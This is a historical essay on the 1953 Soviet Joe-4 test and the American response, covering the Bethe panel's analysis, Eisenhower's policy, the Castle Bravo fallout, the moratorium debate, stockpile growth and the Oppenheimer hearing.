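The panel also expected that the Soviets would find it hard to make larger weapons of this type. Chemical explosives are too weak to compress a large mass enough for fusion to go well, and adding more layers soon makes the bomb too wide for an aircraft. Los Alamos had already met this problem with the Alarm Clock, a layered bomb that Teller proposed in 1946. His colleagues had found no practical way to set it off at the very large size it seemed to require. Still, the panel wrote that the Soviet bomb's yield was "certainly enough to cause concern."

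The panel's picture of the bomb's interior was still secret when Wellerstein and Geist wrote in 2017, and so were the number, order and relative masses of the Soviet layers. Nobody outside the two governments can therefore check whether the panel reconstructed the bomb correctly. Its doubts about larger versions may have rested partly on American calculations for the Alarm Clock, which perhaps differed from the Soviet design. But Soviet documents confirm the panel's central finding, that Joe-4 had one stage. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a note that made public a document on Soviet tests of the 1950s, also supports Herbert York's earlier conclusion that the bomb "was not a superbomb."

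### Ahead or behind?

The argument that the Soviet Union had moved ahead rested on weight. The Soviet test device weighed about 4.5 tons, measured 1.5 meters across, and apparently fit inside the casing of the first Soviet atomic bomb. It was roughly the size and shape of the Nagasaki bomb. The American Mike device was too heavy for any airplane to lift. Until the Americans tested lighter staged bombs in the spring of 1954, the Soviet Union had the only fusion weapon that an airplane could carry.

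The Soviet designers had also used a better fuel, lithium deuteride, which is a solid and needs none of the refrigeration that made Mike so heavy. Teller had suggested it in 1947. But according to Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*, the United States did not start building a plant to supply the right kind of lithium until May 1952, and did not have the minimum it needed until the spring of 1954. Goncharov worked at the Russian weapons laboratory and had access to its documents.

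Joe-4's yield, however, was lower than that of both Mike and King, the all-fission bomb that an American plane had dropped over the Pacific nine months earlier. For a military planner, King is the more relevant comparison, because an aircraft could already deliver it. Goncharov thinks that the prospect of King also explains why the Americans had no weapon like Joe-4. Once Los Alamos saw in 1950 that it could reach several hundred kilotons with fission alone, a layered bomb seemed worth building only if its yield went well past a megaton, and a layered bomb that powerful was impractical. The Soviets were ahead in a kind of bomb that the Americans had considered and passed over.

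Yield relative to weight gives a similar answer. Wellerstein and Geist put Joe-4 at 0.08 kilotons per kilogram, about ten times the figure for the Nagasaki bomb and about a tenth of the figure for the first American hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry.

### Why the name mattered

American experts soon made a habit of saying that Joe-4 was not a "true" hydrogen bomb. The distinction is technically sound, because Joe-4's design, unlike a staged one, did not allow yields to keep growing. But people in Washington also cared about the distinction because of an argument that had begun before the test.

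In the spring of 1952 Bethe had written a history of the American program for the secretary of the Air Force. He argued that Klaus Fuchs could have told the Soviets nothing useful, because the design that worked was so different from the Classical Super Fuchs had known. Teller read the history and disagreed. He thought the two designs were not so different, and pointed out that Fuchs had worked with von Neumann in 1946 on a scheme that used radiation to compress fusion fuel. William Borden, the executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, called Bethe's history a "white wash" and suspected Oppenheimer and the AEC of hiding their own failures. His staff compiled a long chronology that blamed officials and advisers for delaying the hydrogen bomb, and Eisenhower received it in February 1953.

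Both sides of the dispute over the Super could therefore cite Joe-4. If the Soviet Union had a true hydrogen bomb that it could deliver, and the United States did not, then the men who had opposed the Super in 1949 seemed to have given up an American lead. If Joe-4 was only a large boosted fission bomb, their advice had done much less harm than Teller and Borden supposed. Bethe had a stake in the second conclusion, so his later descriptions of the bomb call for some caution, but there is no known reason to doubt the panel's account of the debris.

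Strauss was already suspicious of Oppenheimer and asked for his security file on August 18, while waiting for the analysis. At the end of the month he was annoyed to learn that Oppenheimer had been asking AEC staff about the Soviet tests.

Hewlett and Holl write that the Soviet Union did not have an airborne thermonuclear weapon before the United States did, which is correct only if Joe-4 does not count as one. J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, saw little point in arguing over the name. He told an interviewer that the Soviets had reached 400 kilotons at a reasonable weight by using thermonuclear reactions. "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb?" he said. "Well, why not?" Mike got about the same share of its yield from fusion as Joe-4 did, which supports his view. Whether the bomb had one stage or two would also have mattered little to a city under attack in 1953.

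### What the Soviet designers were doing

Some American scientists thought that the Soviets had cobbled Joe-4 together to make a political statement. The Soviet documents that Wellerstein and Geist used, most of which became available in the decade before they wrote, do not support this. The designers had worked out the layered scheme and chosen lithium deuteride by 1949. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviets' "Joe-4" Bomb Makes its Mark*, the physicist Lev Landau disliked the work and feared prison if he refused it, but his calculations let him predict the bomb's yield more accurately than the Americans could have at the time. The military version was to contain two to three times as much of the scarcest materials as the test device and would probably have been considerably more powerful.

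In private the designers also regarded Joe-4 as a glorified booster, but they planned to develop it into a weapon of a megaton or more, which was larger than the Bethe panel expected. By the middle of 1954 they could see that a bomb small enough to deliver would be hard to push past half a megaton or a megaton without costly tritium. After another year of work they had two designs ready to test by August 1955, the enlarged bomb of 1.8 megatons and a cheaper one of 350 kilotons. The panel was therefore right that the design would scale badly. If it thought that no one could bring the design into the megaton range, it was wrong, though nobody ever tested the larger bomb.

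Soviet leaders held both designs back because a better approach had emerged. In January 1954, five months after Joe-4, Sakharov and his colleague Yakov Zel'dovich wrote a short memorandum about using an atomic bomb to compress a Sloika. Their sketch shows a box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a Sloika at the other. This Soviet version of staging became known as Sakharov's Third Idea and led to the RDS-37 test of November 1955.

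Wellerstein and Geist take the sketch as a sign that the Sloika helped its designers find the answer. Its main weakness was poor compression, and designers who had struggled with that for years had good reason to look for something stronger than chemical explosives. Simplified somewhat and stripped of its explosives, the Sloika could serve as the second stage. The argument is plausible but depends on inference, because there is little record of how the idea arose. Even the people involved disagreed about who had thought of it. Lev Feoktistov, who worked on the project, recalled rumors that the idea came from Zel'dovich, Sakharov, both of them or somebody else.

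In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (2018), Lars-Erik De Geer blames Sakharov's attachment to the Sloika for delaying the breakthrough, much as Teller's attachment to the Classical Super delayed it in the United States. He adds that the Soviets already had a crucial clue. Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, told a conference in 1996 that he had collected documents from Fuchs in London in March 1948, including the 1946 scheme for compressing fuel with radiation.

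The Soviets had Fuchs's scheme, and Wellerstein and Geist agree that he described it in detail, but they find no sign that it led to either the Sloika or RDS-37. Even after Soviet scientists had their own two-stage design, they were unsure whether the American bombs worked the same way, which would be odd if they had copied it. Los Alamos had the same scheme in its files from 1946 and still took five years to see how it could be used. Goncharov's explanation is that neither country could calculate such a complicated explosion well enough in the 1940s to know which ideas were worth pursuing. De Geer reports a rumor of influence in the other direction, based on one man's recollection. Arnold Kramish, who had been the AEC's liaison to the CIA, believed that intelligence about Soviet compression experiments had prompted Ulam's idea in 1951.

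None of this was available to the Americans in 1953. They had the dust, the panel's interpretation of it and a Soviet announcement.

### What Eisenhower was told

Early in 1953 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer urged the government to tell the public much more about the nuclear arms race. Eisenhower liked the idea, and his staff were turning it into a speech under the name Project Candor. On August 10, before the Soviet test had taken place, Charles Norberg, an adviser on the project, proposed a way to use the Soviet claim in Malenkov's speech. In Norberg (1953), *Project Candor Adviser Proposes Using Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Claims*, he expected that people at home and abroad would now wonder whether they had underestimated Soviet science. He argued that the government could answer them without giving away secrets by comparing the two countries' scientific institutions, trained scientists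 and industry as a whole, rather than their bombs. He thought a free society had the advantage in those areas.

Eisenhower was considering an agreement. On September 10 he asked Robert Cutler, his assistant for national security, to find out what Strauss thought of having both countries give some of their fissionable material to the United Nations for peaceful use. He also sent questions about the Soviet test. Strauss replied on September 17, six days after the date of the panel's report (Strauss 1953, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*). He thought the proposal deserved more study but was impractical for now, because the United States knew too little about Soviet stockpiles and production. He also told Eisenhower that the evidence about the test was still incomplete but that the Soviet Union was making substantial progress toward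 hydrogen weapons.

The National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense and foreign policy, met on the same day. Vice President Nixon presided, and Eisenhower is not listed as present. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1953), CIA director Allen Dulles opened with a briefing on Indochina, Trieste, politics in Moscow, Iran and the disappearance of a British defector's wife. The bomb came up later, in Strauss's report on the atomic energy program. Strauss said that the Soviet tests in August had involved more than the government had announced. He said the government would not announce each Soviet test unless it was unusual, because doing so would help Moscow and might alarm people in other countries. He also reported that the American program was on schedule, with the first test of its next series due in February, and that some weapons would be ready for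 emergency use if that test succeeded.

Strauss also warned the council that existing American arms control proposals covered uranium and plutonium but not fusion fuel, which was more plentiful, easier to produce and harder to inspect. Censors have removed parts of the minutes, including some of Strauss's report, but what remains contains no discussion of whether the Soviet bomb was a true hydrogen bomb or how far its design could be developed. The panel's most useful contribution was its view of what the Soviets could build next, and it is hard to tell how much of that reached policymakers.

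Hewlett and Holl blame secrecy for much of the confusion that followed. Some of the AEC's own commissioners apparently did not learn even the simple facts the scientists had established. Reporters guessed, and the AEC would neither confirm nor deny what they wrote. Strauss and others had no clear idea of how the two countries' devices differed, so they felt free to assume the worst.

By early October, officials were contradicting one another in public. Strauss said in a speech on September 30 that the Soviets might have skipped some research on fission weapons to get the hydrogen bomb first. On the same day, Eisenhower told a press conference that they had created a hydrogen bomb. Arthur Flemming, director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, announced that Russia could deliver "the most destructive weapon ever devised by man" to targets in the United States. Charles Wilson, the secretary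 of defense, thought the Soviets were three or four years behind in both the weapons and the aircraft to carry them. Sterling Cole, chairman of the Joint Committee, correctly told the American Legion that the Soviet test had come only nine months after the American one, Mike, but did not mention that Mike had been far more powerful.

On October 8 Eisenhower read the press a more careful statement. He said the Soviets had tested an atomic device that drew part of its force from a thermonuclear reaction, and that they now had "the capability of atomic attack on us." His wording was close to what the panel had found. The day before, he had accepted a proposal from Strauss, the AEC chairman, that officials clear everything they said about thermonuclear weapons with the chairman.

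## How far did the Soviet test change American plans?

The Soviet test changed American plans for producing hydrogen bombs more than it changed plans for designing and testing them. Long before August 12, 1953, Los Alamos had identified a promising fuel for deliverable bombs, the armed forces had asked for such bombs, and construction crews had started work on the test site. The best evidence of the Soviet test's influence is that in December 1953 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for more hydrogen bombs and cited the test as a reason.

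### What was under way before August 1953

Early in 1952 William Foster, the acting secretary of defense, wrote to Acheson and Gordon Dean, the AEC chairman, to argue for a bigger thermonuclear program. In the memorandum, which the State Department later published, he estimated that about 100 readily deliverable hydrogen bombs would be a military asset of the greatest importance. He wrote that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians got there first, and he thought the United States had to assume that they "may be as far along as we are."

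The Soviet Union had not yet tested anything that used fusion. According to Hewlett and Holl, Foster's alarm came from stories about what Fuchs might have given away and from reports about the third Soviet atomic test. Teller briefed a committee of the National Security Council on the subject, and Dean, with some difficulty, convinced the secretaries of state and defense that there was nothing new in Teller's fears. Officials were therefore using Soviet progress to argue for more hydrogen bombs more than a year before the first Soviet fusion test.

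In June 1952 the Joint Chiefs formally asked the AEC for a thermonuclear weapon in the megaton range that would suit the aircraft and other delivery systems of 1954. Designers thought they could meet the request with either a very large fission bomb containing a lot of fusion fuel, similar to the Soviet Sloika, or the new staged design. The fission bomb seemed more likely to work until the Mike test, but it would have been huge, and nobody expected it to lead to anything better. Staging was riskier but promised both smaller weapons and much more powerful ones.

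Plans to produce fuel for the staged weapons also date from before Mike. In August 1951 the AEC approved a small plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate lithium-6, the lighter and rarer form of lithium. Within weeks, Los Alamos saw that lithium deuteride, the solid fuel that the Soviets also chose, might make a "dry" bomb possible, and the AEC doubled the planned capacity. It wanted the plant producing by September 1953, and the first half started up on August 14, two days after Joe-4, though the timing was a coincidence.

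The AEC planned a Pacific test series called Castle for designs that it could turn into weapons. After Mike's success, it postponed the series from the autumn of 1953 to early 1954, which gave the laboratories time for preliminary experiments in Nevada, a larger supply of lithium-6 and a better chance of good weather. It also moved the biggest tests from Enewetak, where Mike had destroyed an island, to Bikini, about 180 miles to the east. The first 39 construction workers landed on Bikini on October 2, 1952, a month before Mike.

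One of the Nevada experiments, a 61-kiloton explosion called Climax, supplied information that the Castle designers needed. Eisenhower approved it but had some misgivings because earlier tests that spring had dropped fallout on towns in Utah.

On July 23, 1953, three weeks before Joe-4, Alvin Graves, the scientific director of the tests, defended a list of six Castle shots to the commissioners, who were under pressure to cut it. The first three were high-yield devices that would lead to bombs for the B-36, the Air Force's largest bomber. They were meant to secure what the AEC called an "emergency capability," a few hydrogen bombs that the Air Force could use in a war before regular production started. If the dry fuel failed, Los Alamos could fall back on a weapon version of Mike, which was bulky and needed refrigeration. The fourth shot would test a smaller, lighter device for the new B-47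 jet. Livermore wanted the last two so it could explore much smaller hydrogen weapons.

Eisenhower inherited this program and had doubts about where it led. A week after his election in November 1952, Roy Snapp, the AEC's secretary, told him about Mike at a golf club in Georgia. Eisenhower saw no need "for us to build enough destructive power to destroy everything," and said that complete destruction was "the negation of peace." He said the country needed enough force to counter the Soviet threat, but that he did not fear the Russians and did not think fear of them should influence foreign policy. He also noticed that nuclear weapons were cheap and getting cheaper. He let the program continue, and within a few months the AEC told him to expect the emergency capability after a full-scale test early in 1954.

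### What changed that autumn

In September 1953, AEC staff argued that the Soviet test had made the hydrogen program more important, but the schedule did not speed up. Before Joe-4, the AEC had been aiming to hold the first Castle test on February 15, 1954. In a letter that September asking the Defense Department to support Castle, Strauss gave March 1 as the earliest feasible date, based on the supply of lithium-6, the time the laboratories needed to make, ship and assemble the devices, and the pace of construction on the two atolls. Hewlett and Holl attribute most of the two-week delay to slow construction at Bikini.

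Joe-4 may have had more effect on production. On September 30 the AEC approved a second lithium plant at Oak Ridge, larger than the one that had just opened. The Defense Department had not yet asked for the extra material, and officials at the Bureau of the Budget were dismayed to learn that the AEC had acted on a guess about future demand. Strauss got the money by going straight to the budget director. Hewlett and Holl write that Joe-4 had raised anxiety in the AEC and its laboratories. But the commissioners approved the plant mainly because they were betting that dry bombs would work, in which case the first plant could not supply enough fuel.

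The Joint Chiefs sent the AEC new weapons requirements by late September and stated them formally on December 15. They wrote that the Soviet test threatened America's "substantial lead in destructive capability" and that the Soviet Union would gain nuclear superiority by 1958 unless the United States produced thermonuclear weapons much faster. They proposed to use most of the country's production capacity for high-yield hydrogen bombs and low-yield fission weapons, and to make fewer very large fission bombs.

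Joe-4 was weak evidence for that forecast, since Bethe's panel had doubted that the Soviets could make much larger bombs of the same type. The Joint Chiefs relied more on cost. They wrote that hydrogen bombs were "the cheapest method to obtain high-yield weapons," so the Soviet Union would naturally choose them. The same reasoning would have led the United States to choose them even if Joe-4 had never exploded. The United States had also already paid for much of the capacity the Joint Chiefs wanted to use. AEC spending had risen from $1.6 billion in fiscal 1952 to $4.1 billion in fiscal 1953, and the AEC was building enormous plants in Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and South Carolina.

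The AEC's commissioners discussed the request on December 23. Strauss wanted to act quickly, but first to confirm that the Joint Chiefs had worked out the numbers from actual targets rather than just from what they thought the AEC could produce. Another commissioner, Eugene Zuckert, was not convinced that they had. He estimated that the stockpile would equal several billion tons of TNT by 1957, and thought the United States might by then be able to destroy all the farmland in the Soviet Union. He did not want the AEC to question the military's judgment on military matters, but he thought the president should understand what he was approving.

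Strauss and Wilson, the secretary of defense, put the matter to Eisenhower in a joint letter. He signed the directive on February 6, 1954, before anyone had tested a dry hydrogen bomb.

### Strategy and the hydrogen bomb

Eisenhower's thinking about war with the Soviet Union was at its darkest in the weeks after Joe-4. Early in September 1953 he wrote to Dulles that if Soviet leaders understood these weapons and still refused international control, Americans had to assume that they planned to use them. The United States would then have to stay constantly ready to inflict greater damage than it suffered. He feared that the cost of doing this indefinitely would drive the country into war or "some form of dictatorial government." In that case, he wrote, Americans might have to ask whether duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate."

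Historians generally agree that Eisenhower rejected preventive war. On October 30 he approved a strategy that relied on deterrence instead, the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1953), usually known as NSC 162/2. Work on it had begun before the Soviet test. As part of that work, Project Solarium, in which separate teams argued for rival strategies, held its first full session on June 26, according to the State Department's *United States National Security Policy*.

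NSC 162/2 contains one direct prediction about the Soviet hydrogen bomb, that the growing Soviet ability to attack the United States with atomic weapons "will be materially enhanced by hydrogen weapons." The council thought the Soviets already had enough bombs and aircraft to do serious damage on one-way missions, and might soon be able to strike a crippling blow. Even so, it did not expect them to start a general war before mid-1955. It foresaw a time of "atomic plenty," when either side could devastate the other and neither could prevent retaliation. Both might then hesitate to start a war, unless the Soviet leaders believed a surprise attack could destroy the American ability to strike back.

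The council responded with a military posture built around "massive retaliatory damage." It also wanted to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy, and nuclear weapons appealed to Eisenhower partly because they cost less than large armies. The council provided that if hostilities broke out, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions." The State and Defense Departments soon disagreed about what this provision meant, according to Smith (1953), *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*.

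Joe-4 gave the planners another reason to prepare for Soviet retaliation, but they were already worried about Soviet fission bombs and cost. The council's reasoning about retaliation did not depend on the size of the bombs.

### Castle and the fallout from Bravo

The planners of Castle worried more about spies than about fallout. After expensive precautions for Mike, which had dropped almost no fallout nearby, Graves had some trouble convincing the armed forces to prepare for evacuations again. The task force closed a large area of ocean to outsiders, mainly to keep Soviet ships from collecting samples. Hewlett and Holl call it misleading to describe this zone as a "danger area." The scientists meant to fire only when the winds would carry the fallout northeast, away from the Marshall Islands. But two of the atolls, Rongelap and Ailinginae, lay little more than fifty miles east-northeast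 of Bikini, and the scientists knew that a wrong forecast could put them in the fallout's path. The Interior Department recommended drawing the zone's eastern boundary to exclude them, because including them would have meant moving their inhabitants for the whole test series.

Bravo, the first test of a dry staged device, was ready at the end of February 1954. The weather had been almost perfect on February 27 but had worsened slightly since. At briefings the night before the test, the commanders focused on light winds between 7,000 and 11,000 feet, which could carry the radioactive cloud toward the inhabited islands to the east. They judged the forecast favorable, though not ideal, and feared that postponing would push the series into a long spell of bad weather. They fired Bravo on schedule on the morning of March 1.

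Bravo yielded 15 megatons, although its designers had estimated 6 megatons as the most likely yield. They had treated most of the lithium in the fuel as nearly inert, but it took part in the reaction. The United States therefore set its record for yield largely by mistake, and neither the Soviet test nor the Joint Chiefs' new requirements explain the excess.

Fallout reached Navy ships about thirty miles from the explosion. Radiation on their decks rose as high as 5 roentgens an hour, and the crews stayed below in stifling heat for more than four hours. For comparison, the AEC's limit for people living near the Nevada test site was 3.9 roentgens over thirteen weeks. The crews were trained to wash down the decks, and the ships had orders to steam away.

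Fallout fell on Rongelap as a white powder for hours, and the Navy did not evacuate the islanders until March 3. Many had burns and lost hair, and many developed thyroid disease years later. The fallout also reached Ailinginae, Utirik and an American weather station on Rongerik. Altogether, it exposed more than 200 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. It settled on the *Lucky Dragon* too, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23 that was east of Bikini and outside the closed area. The men were ill when they reached port two weeks later, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

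Castle continued until mid-May. Two more of its explosions far exceeded predictions. Romeo yielded 11 megatons instead of the expected 4, and Yankee yielded 13.5 instead of 8. The Energy Department's official list gives 6.9 megatons for Union and 1.69 for Nectar. Only Koon, Livermore's test, fell far short of its prediction, at 110 kilotons. Dry fuel worked so well that Los Alamos could abandon the refrigerated design it had kept as a fallback, and within months the United States had hydrogen bombs for emergency use.

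### The proposal to stop testing

The fallout made nuclear testing an international issue. In April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, called for a halt to tests, and Eisenhower's government considered whether to agree to a moratorium. The National Security Council gave the question to a committee of Dulles, Wilson and Strauss, led by Dulles. The Defense Department opposed a moratorium in writing before the committee made its recommendation.

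According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1954), Dulles told Eisenhower on June 23 that all three members had wanted to support a moratorium but could not justify one. He called this an illustration of "the power of reason against the power of will." He also said that the conclusion depended on two assumptions and might change if the council reconsidered them.

One assumption was that the United States would keep opposing the abolition of nuclear weapons except as part of general disarmament. A country with this position had to avoid treating nuclear weapons as morally worse than other weapons, and a special ban on testing them would treat them that way.

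The other assumption was that a pause until January 1956 would help the United States, which had just finished Castle, because the Soviets would probably want to test that summer. A longer pause would hurt the United States. The committee had considered a moratorium that ended in January 1956 and exempted explosions below 100 kilotons, but Dulles thought the Soviets would quickly see that Washington had chosen the terms to its own advantage, and that the proposal would then be bad propaganda for the United States.

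Strauss explained that the date mattered because the Air Force would need a small megaton weapon to destroy incoming bombers, and the laboratories could not test one before 1956. The Joint Chiefs considered the weapon almost indispensable. Eisenhower asked how high it would have to explode to destroy the aircraft and spare the city below. Strauss said that at ten miles or more the city would escape serious damage, even from fallout. According to the minutes, no one asked whether a one-megaton weapon was the right size for shooting down airplanes.

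Strauss also doubted that the United States could enforce a ban. The Soviets could probably hide tests of up to 50 kilotons, he said, and measurements from a distance had a large margin of error. He thought a halt to testing would be somewhat illusory while both countries kept making weapons. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, was a little more optimistic about detecting violations. He wanted a less negative answer and asked the council to add "at this time" to its refusal.

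The problem of hidden tests was less serious for large weapons. By Strauss's own estimate, a ban on tests above 100 kilotons would have covered only explosions at least twice as large as any the Soviets could conceal. It would also have stopped the tests needed to keep increasing yields. Fermi and Rabi had made a similar point in 1949, when they proposed a pledge that each country could check from outside. If both sides had paused testing until January 1956, the Soviet Union could not have tested RDS-37, its first staged bomb, in November 1955. The Americans could not have known this in 1954, but the committee did recognize that a short pause would favor the United States. The committee rejected the idea mainly because it would look self-serving and because the members expected the United States to need more tests afterwards.

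Eisenhower accepted the committee's conclusion but strongly disputed its first assumption. He said he would be the first to endorse abolishing atomic weapons, with or without general disarmament, if anyone could show him how to be certain they were gone. He was sure that American resources would win any other kind of war, but the prospect of atomic war frightened the United States "for the first time in its history" because of the danger of a surprise attack. Dulles agreed that abolition might suit the United States, although it would return the contest to conventional arms, where the Soviets were stronger. Eisenhower corrected him, saying that the Soviets had only "initial superiority."

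The council decided not to agree to a moratorium "at this time" and ordered a faster review of its disarmament policy. The two countries did not suspend testing until the end of 1958, and a treaty restricting tests came later.

### The stockpile

American forces changed enormously after Castle. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*; the average yields are calculated from them.

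| Year | Weapons | Total megatons | Average yield (kilotons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35 | 80 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 59 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 62 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 200 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1,190 |
| 1956 | 3,692 | 9,189 | 2,490 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3,170 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 17,304 | 2,360 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 19,055 | 1,550 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,100 |
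| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 | 490 |

Between 1953 and 1957 the number of American weapons grew almost fivefold, while their combined yield grew about 240-fold. Zuckert had alarmed his colleagues with an estimate of several billion tons of TNT for 1957, and the actual figure was 17.5 billion. Hydrogen bombs account for most of the increase. Their designs came from a program that was under way before Joe-4, but the speed of production was partly due to the priorities that the Joint Chiefs set afterwards. The test's share of the increase can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many bombs the Joint Chiefs would have requested without it.

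The average yield of American weapons peaked in 1957, before the testing pause and well before any treaty. Over the next three years the number of weapons more than tripled, but total megatonnage rose by only about 17 percent because smaller weapons made up more of the stockpile. In 1961 total megatonnage fell by nearly half, even though the stockpile grew by 3,591 weapons.

In an article published two months before Joe-4, Oppenheimer warned that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would be little comfort once the Russians had their two-thousandth. The American stockpile passed 20,000 weapons in 1961 and peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). By 1967 its total yield was more than a third below the 1960 peak.

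## Why did Edward Teller press for bombs of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons?

In July 1954, two months after the Castle tests ended, Edward Teller described two new devices to the General Advisory Committee (GAC), one yielding 1,000 megatons and the other 10,000. The larger would have about thirty times the combined yield of every weapon in the American stockpile that year.

Teller had just been through a bad two years. He had won a second weapons laboratory, but all three devices it had tested had failed. He had also testified against Oppenheimer, and some physicists he had known since the war would no longer shake his hand. The laboratory and the testimony both grew out of an older argument about whether the United States could have had the hydrogen bomb sooner.

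### The charge of delay

Teller thought that the United States had wasted the years from 1945 to 1950, and he blamed Oppenheimer above all. He argued that the country could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had encouraged physicists to stay at Los Alamos after the war and work on the Super. In May 1952 he told FBI agents that Oppenheimer had hindered the project, and that he would do almost anything to get him off the GAC. Oppenheimer's term ended that summer, and Truman did not reappoint him.

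Bethe gave the opposite account in the secret history he wrote that spring and in a longer version two years later. The Super of 1946 did not work, Teller's early calculations about it were wrong, and until about 1950 nobody had computers good enough to determine whether it would work. More physicists would therefore have meant more work on a design that was bound to fail. Los Alamos had spent those years improving fission bombs, and a staged weapon needs a good fission bomb as its primary. Bethe thought staging, the idea that finally worked, was largely an accident that nobody could have scheduled.

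Teller's best evidence for a four-year delay is how quickly the new design came once the work had priority. Truman gave his order in January 1950, and Ulam and Teller had the design thirteen months later. Much of the progress in between came from showing that the old design failed, and a larger group might have shown that earlier, even with slower computers. But Ulam was thinking about better fission bombs when he had the idea of using one explosion to compress a second charge, and a laboratory that had put everyone on the Super in 1946 might have missed it. The four-year figure is a guess that no evidence could confirm.

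The argument might have stayed among physicists if William Borden of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had not taken it up. In January 1953, while his staff were finishing their chronology of the delay, the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret extract from it on an overnight train to Washington. The FBI never found it. Eisenhower was furious, and Borden left his job a few months later. In November he wrote to J. Edgar Hoover that "more probably than not" Oppenheimer was a Soviet agent.

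### A second laboratory

Teller left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951, shortly after Norris Bradbury, its director, put another physicist in charge of building the Mike device. He was already campaigning for a second laboratory, arguing that Los Alamos was too cautious and would do better with a competitor. Most of the GAC disagreed, because a new laboratory would take scarce people from the old one just as it was succeeding. The Air Force supported Teller and looked into setting up its own laboratory. The prospect of losing control over weapons research helped change the AEC's mind.

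Ernest Lawrence offered a former naval air station at Livermore, an hour's drive from his Berkeley laboratory, as the site for the new laboratory. He also offered Herbert York, a 30-year-old physicist on his staff, to run it. At first the AEC wanted Livermore mainly to help with measurements at Los Alamos's tests. Teller threatened to stay away until he was assured that it would work on hydrogen bombs. Livermore opened in September 1952, two months before Los Alamos exploded Mike without Teller.

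York later said that, from the beginning, the laboratory's staff did not wait for the armed forces to say what they wanted. They tried to build the smallest device, the lightest, or the one with the most yield for its weight, and trusted that the military would find a use for it. Los Alamos already had the orders for ordinary weapons, so a new laboratory had good reason to work at the extremes. It also took more risks, at first without success.

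Livermore fired its first device, Ruth, in Nevada on March 31, 1953. It used a compound of uranium and hydrogen instead of uranium metal, an idea that had interested Teller during the war. The yield was about 200 tons, a small fraction of what the designers had hoped for, and much of the steel tower holding the device was still standing. A second test of the same type, Ray, yielded another 200 tons eleven days later.

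The Castle series in the Pacific was Livermore's chance to show that it could make a hydrogen bomb. Its test, Koon, came on April 7, 1954, after Los Alamos's successes with Bravo and Romeo. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Forty-first Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1954) give Koon's predicted yield as 1 to 4 megatons and its actual yield as 130 kilotons, though the official figure is now 110 kilotons. Nearly all of the yield probably came from the primary, which means that the staging had not worked. Livermore had a second device ready, and *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) states that it worked on the same principle and that the AEC cancelled it. According to the minutes, Livermore requested the cancellation.

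Livermore had tested three devices in its first nineteen months, and none had come close to its expected yield. Five days after Koon, the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance began in Washington.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

After Borden's letter to Hoover reached Eisenhower, the president ordered officials in December 1953 to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information until the matter was settled. Oppenheimer was by then only a consultant to the AEC. Kenneth Nichols, the agency's general manager, sent him a long list of charges. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, whom the government had known about for years, and a false story he had told security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of Soviet intelligence. In the last charge, Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, had kept opposing it after Truman's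 decision, and had led an opposition that "has definitely slowed down its development."

Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing. The board consisted of Gordon Gray, a university president, who chaired it; the industrialist Thomas Morgan; and the chemist Ward Evans. It heard about forty witnesses between April 12 and May 6. The AEC hired a trial lawyer, Roger Robb, to conduct the case against Oppenheimer. Robb could read classified documents that Oppenheimer's own lawyers could not see. When Oppenheimer said that the GAC had not heard from Glenn Seaborg before its meeting in 1949, Robb produced the letter in which Seaborg had reluctantly declined to oppose the Super. Oppenheimer had forgotten the letter, and he could not have checked because he had no access to his own secret files.

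Robb treated the 1949 advice as a sign of something worse than bad judgment. He asked why Oppenheimer, who had had no moral objection to the atomic bomb, acquired one to the hydrogen bomb just as the Soviet Union got into the race. Oppenheimer answered that the committee had never called the weapon infeasible. He had dropped his opposition after the design of 1951, which he called "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against trying it. He said that when people see something like that, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He was explaining his own change of mind, but this is also a good short account of how designers came to want larger bombs.

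Fermi and Rabi defended the position they had taken in 1949. Fermi told the board he had thought that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born." Rabi was angry that the hearing was taking place. He said the AEC could simply have stopped asking for Oppenheimer's advice, reminded the board of what Oppenheimer had already given the country, and asked, "What more do you want, mermaids?" Bethe testified that Oppenheimer's loyalty was beyond doubt. He also said that he had made his own decision in 1949 not to work on the Super.

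Teller testified on April 28, three weeks after Koon. He said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal and acknowledged that Oppenheimer had warmly supported the new design in 1951. But he repeated that the bomb had come about four years late, and that Oppenheimer's actions had often seemed to him confused and complicated. He said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more." When Gray asked whether clearing Oppenheimer would endanger national security, Teller replied that if the question was one of wisdom and judgment since 1945, it would be wiser not to grant clearance.

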